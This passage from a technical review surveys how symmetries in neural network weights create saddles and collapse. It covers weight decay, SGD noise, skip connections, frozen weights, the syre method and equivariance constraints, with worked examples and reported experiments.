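Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on networks with sigmoid activation and one or two inputs. They arranged the neurons' initial weights on a surface with two holes, so that merging would visibly change its shape. Training with small learning rates deformed the surface but kept its holes, while large learning rates could destroy them. In a network trained on MNIST, they started the neurons on a sphere and counted the separate pieces, loops and cavities during training. These counts stayed constant at a small learning rate and changed at a large one, and the network learned the task in both cases.

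Ordinary training often crosses the threshold. In full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to about 2/η, which is called the edge of stability. At that point ηK is about 2, so neither the guarantee against merging nor Lee and colleagues' theorem applies. Yang and colleagues suggest that training then enters a second phase, in which merging neurons simplify the network. Their theorem leaves merging possible but does not establish how often it happens, and Yang and colleagues did not test the theorem on large models.

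## Noise, weight decay and networks with the symmetry removed

Gradient descent on the training loss moves away from a strict symmetric saddle along its downward directions. Weight decay can remove those directions, and the randomness of training on small batches can outweigh their effect. Either way, training can end with dead neurons, identical neurons or low-rank weight matrices. Several groups have therefore removed the symmetry to see whether networks train better without it.

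### Mirror symmetry and weight decay

*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) treats permutation, rescaling and rotation together through the reflections they contain. A reflection leaves one part of the weights unchanged and flips the sign of the rest, which has length s.

- Exchanging two neurons is a reflection, and s = 0 where the neurons are identical.
- Flipping the signs of all the weights of a linear or tanh neuron is a reflection, and s = 0 where the neuron is dead.
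- Flipping the sign of one hidden direction between two linear layers is a reflection, and s = 0 where neither layer uses that direction, which lowers the rank of both.

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss, which raises the curvature by λ in every direction. Reflections don't change the length of θ, so the penalty preserves every reflection symmetry, but it breaks rescaling by any factor other than 1 or −1.

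Setting the flipped part to zero reduces the penalty by (λ/2)s². According to Ziyin's theorem, enough weight decay makes this reduction exceed any increase in the training loss, but that is true of any loss, symmetric or not. The symmetry matters close to s = 0, where the training loss is an even function of s. The loss therefore changes in proportion to s², and a finite λ is enough to make s = 0 a local minimum. Without the symmetry, the loss would generally have a slope at s = 0, and weight decay would shrink s without making it exactly zero.

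The theorem also says that above some λ every minimum has s = 0. If λ exceeds the steepest downward curvature anywhere on the loss surface, the total loss is strictly convex, so its single minimum has s = 0. (Ziyin's proof omits a minus sign here. As written, a nonconvex loss would meet the condition with no weight decay at all.)

The linear neuron from earlier sections shows the change. With weight decay its loss is

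½(ab − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²).

The Hessian at the origin has λ on the diagonal and −1 off the diagonal, so the curvature is λ − 1 along a = b and λ + 1 along a = −b. The origin is a saddle when λ < 1 and a minimum when λ ≥ 1. The table compares this neuron with a model that replaces the product ab with a single weight p and has loss ½(p − 1)² + (λ/2)p².

| λ | Minima (a, b) | Product ab | Curvature at the origin along a = b | Single weight p |
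|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole curve ab = 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | ±(0.95, 0.95) | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | ±(0.71, 0.71) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | ±(0.32, 0.32) | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

For a given product p, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|p|, so the two weights together pay a penalty of λ|p|. Statisticians use this penalty, called the lasso, because it sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The single weight pays (λ/2)p², which never does. Weight decay also slows training before λ reaches 1, because the weights grow away from the origin at rate 1 − λ. (This loss does not satisfy the theorem's assumption that curvature has a lower bound, since at (t, t) it has curvature 1 − t² in one direction. The direct calculation gives the same conclusion.)

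With several hidden neurons, each singular direction has its own threshold. For example, a two-layer linear network trained to fit diag(4, 1) with weight decay λ = 2 learns diag(2, 0), dropping the second direction.

Weight decay can also turn a saddle with identical neurons into a minimum. In the earlier two-variable loss, this happens to the saddle on the line w₁ = w₂ at λ ≈ 0.048. This value is less than the saddle's original downward curvature of 0.079 because weight decay also moves the point toward the origin, where the downward curvature is weaker.

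Depth makes the effect much stronger. In a chain of three linear weights, whose Hessian at the origin is zero, any positive λ turns the origin into a local minimum. For λ below about 0.4, a lower minimum exists elsewhere, but training may not reach it. With λ = 0.01, weights that start equal and smaller than about 0.01 shrink to zero.

Ziyin looked for these effects in larger models. In a ResNet18, a convolutional network with about ten million weights, the 128 neurons in one late layer formed blocks with strongly correlated activity after training on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.001. Such blocks were rare without weight decay. Near-duplicate neurons would produce these correlations, though correlated activity is weaker evidence of duplication than matching weights. In a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, stronger weight decay lowered the ranks of the query and key matrices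 together, as expected from their shared rotation symmetry.

### How gradient noise can hold training at a saddle

SGD cannot move the weights off a fixed subspace, whichever training examples are in the batch. Close to the subspace, a step of size η multiplies the weights' distance s from it by 1 − ηh, where h is the curvature of that batch's loss in the direction of s.

Suppose the curvature h is −5 on half the batches and 4 on the other half. The average curvature is −0.5, so the point is a saddle. At η = 0.1, gradient descent on the full dataset multiplies s by 1.05 per step, which makes it about 130 times larger after 100 steps. SGD multiplies s by 1.5 on some steps and by 0.6 on others. Two steps, one of each kind, multiply s by 0.9, so after 100 steps s has typically fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value. At η = 0.02 the factors are 1.1 and 0.92, their product is 1.012, and SGD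 escapes the saddle. The threshold is η = 0.05, where the product of the two factors is 1.

In general, s shrinks if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. Ziyin uses this condition to explain why SGD with a large learning rate can converge to saddles. Lee and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only gradient descent on a fixed loss. The random displacements that Du, Lee and colleagues added to gradient descent help it escape saddles, because their size does not depend on s, whereas batch noise shrinks in proportion to s.

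Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, derive a similar condition for a continuous-time model of SGD. In one dimension, a symmetric point attracts training if

L″ + ½D″ > 0,

where L″ is the curvature of the loss at the point and D is the strength of the noise as a function of position. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. For the double well ¼(θ² − μ)² with noise of size ζθ, the weight settles near ±√μ when ζ is small. Once ζ² exceeds 2μ, it collapses to θ = 0, which is a local maximum of the loss. With more dimensions, Chen and colleagues have a sufficient condition but not a necessary one.

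They also analyze a two-layer linear network, under assumptions about the noise and the initial weights. With learning rate η and noise amplitude ζ, the network never learns a direction whose strength in the data is below ηζ²/2. For example, if ηζ² = 3, the threshold is 1.5, so the network learns a direction of strength 4 but not one of strength 1. This can improve performance on new data if the weak directions are mostly noise. Lowering the learning rate later also lowers the threshold, so some of these directions can start to grow, but by then they are so close to zero that growing takes a long time.

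Chen and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with GELU in place of ReLU. They counted two neurons as identical if their weight vectors differed by at most 10% of their length. Many layers ended up with large groups of nearly identical neurons, and larger learning rates generally left fewer independent ones. Training longer at a learning rate of 0.1 before dropping it to 0.01 produced networks with fewer independent neurons and higher test accuracy, even though accuracy had already leveled off before the drop.

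The formula for D predicts stronger attraction with smaller batches, but changing the batch size had complicated effects on the number of independent neurons. The evidence for the mechanism in deep networks therefore comes mainly from the learning-rate results.

### Skip connections

If symmetric saddles slow training, removing the symmetry should speed it up. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2017) uses this idea to explain why skip connections help. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so two neurons with identical weights still produce different outputs.

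One study compared three types of network on CIFAR-100, each with 20 hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons, using 50 runs per type. The types had no skip connections, skip connections between neighboring layers, or skip connections between all pairs of layers. The networks with the most skip connections trained fastest and had the smallest share of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues, while the plain ones trained slowest and had the largest. The order was reversed for negative eigenvalues, so the faster networks had more directions in which the loss curves downward.

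Ordinary skip connections remove only part of the permutation symmetry. Applying the same reordering to every hidden layer still preserves the function, so the number of orderings falls from (128!)²⁰ to 128!. Exchanging two neurons now leaves the weights unchanged only if the neurons match in every layer. Random orthogonal matrices in the skip connections also remove this remaining symmetry, and networks with them trained slightly better than networks with ordinary skip connections. Orhan and Pitkow attribute part of that gain to ReLU neurons that switch off, which block an ordinary skip connection but only weaken a dense one.

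Skip connections also keep gradients from shrinking as they pass back through many layers, which could explain the faster training without any role for symmetry. Orhan and Pitkow ran several checks on this:

- They trained 100 plain networks with 30 hidden layers, which differed only in their random starts and batches. The ten worst had more similar neurons, smaller incoming weights and more near-zero eigenvalues than the ten best.
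- They penalized each bias for straying from its own random target, which breaks permutation symmetry without skip connections. This improved on the plain networks, although gradients still shrank at the start of training. An ordinary penalty on the biases did not help.
- They made the skip matrices less orthogonal while keeping their eigenvalues the same size. Training got worse although gradients did not shrink.

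The first check found only a correlation, and slow training could be what keeps neurons similar. The second is stronger evidence because the penalty doesn't change which functions the network can compute. Networks with the bias penalty still trained worse than those with skip connections, and a single normalization layer closed much of the gap. Orhan and Pitkow conclude that removing these degeneracies is only one of the reasons skip connections work.

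In linear networks, skip connections don't remove the symmetries or the saddles. Orhan and Pitkow point out that replacing W by I + W shifts every saddle to a new position but leaves the shape of the landscape unchanged. Ziyin factored a 200 × 200 matrix with noisy SGD and found that the solution lost rank unless the two factors had skip connections. Ziyin describes the skip connections as removing the rotation symmetry, but the runs used no weight decay, so the two versions differ only in where training starts.

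### Freezing some of the weights

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) designed networks without permutation symmetry in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. Their main method freezes a few of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a pattern that no other neuron in the layer shares, so exchanging two neurons changes the function.

Halfway along the straight line between two independently trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the loss rose by 2.64 for standard networks, 0.51 after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's, and 0.03 for networks with frozen weights. Along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones, the training loss never rose for any of the 300 ResNets with frozen weights, compared with 26% of the standard ones.

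These landscapes look simpler, but the networks trained more slowly. Standard ResNets took 11 epochs on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while those with the most and largest frozen weights took up to 72. Across two sets of 10,000 ResNets with varied training settings, test accuracy averaged 73.8% for standard networks and 64.0% for those with frozen weights.

Much of this is due to the frozen weights. They worked best when they were far larger than the trainable ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 compared with 0.03, so every neuron receives a strong random signal that training cannot remove. They may also limit what the network can compute. Lim and colleagues prove that their networks can approximate any continuous function, but only if the number of frozen weights per neuron grows more slowly than the fourth root of the width (4 at width 256). Their proof that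 freezing removes permutation symmetry covers weights frozen at zero, not the large values they used. Removing the symmetry also changed the conditioning and possibly the available functions, so the slower training and simpler landscapes don't show whether symmetry itself helps or hurts.

Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over the weights, showed the clearest gain. A 16-layer Bayesian network reached 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its standard form and 55.2% with frozen weights. With eight layers, the difference was under one percentage point. The usual method fits a distribution with a single peak, but the true distribution has many equivalent peaks because neurons can be reordered. The gain could therefore come from a better fit and have little to do with saddles.

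*The Empirical Impact of Reducing Symmetries on the Performance of Deep Ensembles* (Chernov and Novitskij, 2025) reused the method on five datasets, including MNIST and California house prices. Single networks with frozen weights were sometimes worse than standard ones. But they gained more from averaging the predictions of up to 64 networks, and their ensembles tended to outperform ensembles of standard networks. The results were inconclusive for mixtures of experts, where a second network sets how much each member contributes to the prediction.

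According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), two neurons with different frozen weights may both be able to compute the same feature, but one may need much larger trainable weights to do it. If the inputs occupy few enough dimensions, the trainable weights can fully compensate for the frozen ones, so every neuron can compute the same functions.

When a neuron's trainable incoming weights reach every direction in which the inputs vary, freezing its other incoming weights does not remove the saddles that come from duplicating neurons. Suppose the network is at a critical point and neuron A has a nonzero outgoing weight. The average that determines the gradient of A's incoming weights, ⟨e(x) σ′(w·x) x⟩, is then zero in all of those directions. A neuron B that computes the same feature has the same average, so the gradient of its incoming weights is zero too. If all the outgoing weights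 are trainable, A and B can split A's outgoing weight in any proportion, and every split is a critical point, even though exchanging A and B changes the function. Weight decay breaks this, because A and B have different penalties.

### Moving the target of weight decay

*Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2024) introduces syre, a method that changes only the weight decay penalty. It pulls each weight toward its own small random value instead of zero. The training loss keeps its symmetries, but if it has countably many reflection symmetries, the total loss almost surely has none of them. For rotation symmetry, which includes uncountably many reflections, the method also gives each weight a slightly different decay strength.

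At a point with two identical neurons, the penalty now pushes the neurons apart with a force proportional to λ and to the size of the random values. When a two-layer ReLU network was trained on MNIST in the ordinary way, the more identical neurons it started with, the higher the loss at which it got stuck. With syre, the starting point no longer affected the final loss.

This test avoids the main problem with freezing weights because the network can still represent every function it could before. Ziyin and colleagues compared the two methods on a regression model where each coefficient is a product of two weights. Syre prevented collapse, but freezing 30% of the weights did not. Freezing 30% of each factor at random leaves both weights trainable in about half of the products, and those products keep the rescaling symmetry.

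For a ResNet18 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, syre with small random values made no significant difference over ten runs. It helped where networks were already collapsing:

- In a network that learned image features without labels, features from the last layer gave 22.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 46.8% for an earlier layer. Syre raised the last-layer figure to about 32%. Ziyin and colleagues say that symmetry explains about half of the gap between the layers, but their numbers give about 40%.
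- On a sequence of ten versions of MNIST with scrambled pixels, an ordinary network lost rank and accuracy from task to task, while one with syre kept both.
- A simulated ant learned to walk on ground whose friction kept changing. Its policy network kept its rank and performance with syre, while ordinary training lost both.

Syre does not remove the preference for small weights. In the linear neuron example with λ = 2, pulling both weights toward 0.01 instead of zero moves the minimum from the origin to about (0.02, 0.02), so the neuron contributes almost nothing either way. Some of the reported gains in rank may also come from small shifts away from zero that contribute almost nothing, because they count eigenvalues above a very small threshold. The accuracy gains do not depend on a threshold.

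### Loosening an equivariance constraint

Removing a constraint can also change which symmetries act on the weights. This happens in the equivariant networks of Xie and Smidt, where identical neurons can form a barrier to gradient flow. In their main example, three inputs feed three hidden neurons, and the constraint leaves only two free weights. One weight connects each neuron to its own input, and the second connects it to the remaining two inputs. The neurons are identical when the two weights are equal, which happens along a line in the plane of possible weights.

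A student with this constraint, trained to imitate a teacher of the same kind, reached zero loss when it started on one side of the line and got stuck at a worse minimum when it started on the other. Xie and Smidt then removed the constraint from a stuck student and continued training. The minimum was now a saddle, because the Hessian of the unconstrained network had a negative eigenvalue there. The loss fell to zero. Along the way, the student's outputs temporarily stopped transforming in step with its inputs. By the end they were in step again, and the student's hidden neurons were in a different order from the teacher's.

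The constrained student could already match the teacher exactly, so extra capacity does not explain this escape. Removing the constraint let training go around the line to a reordered copy of the solution, which the constraint had excluded. Xie and Smidt do not know in general when removing a constraint turns a bad minimum into a saddle.
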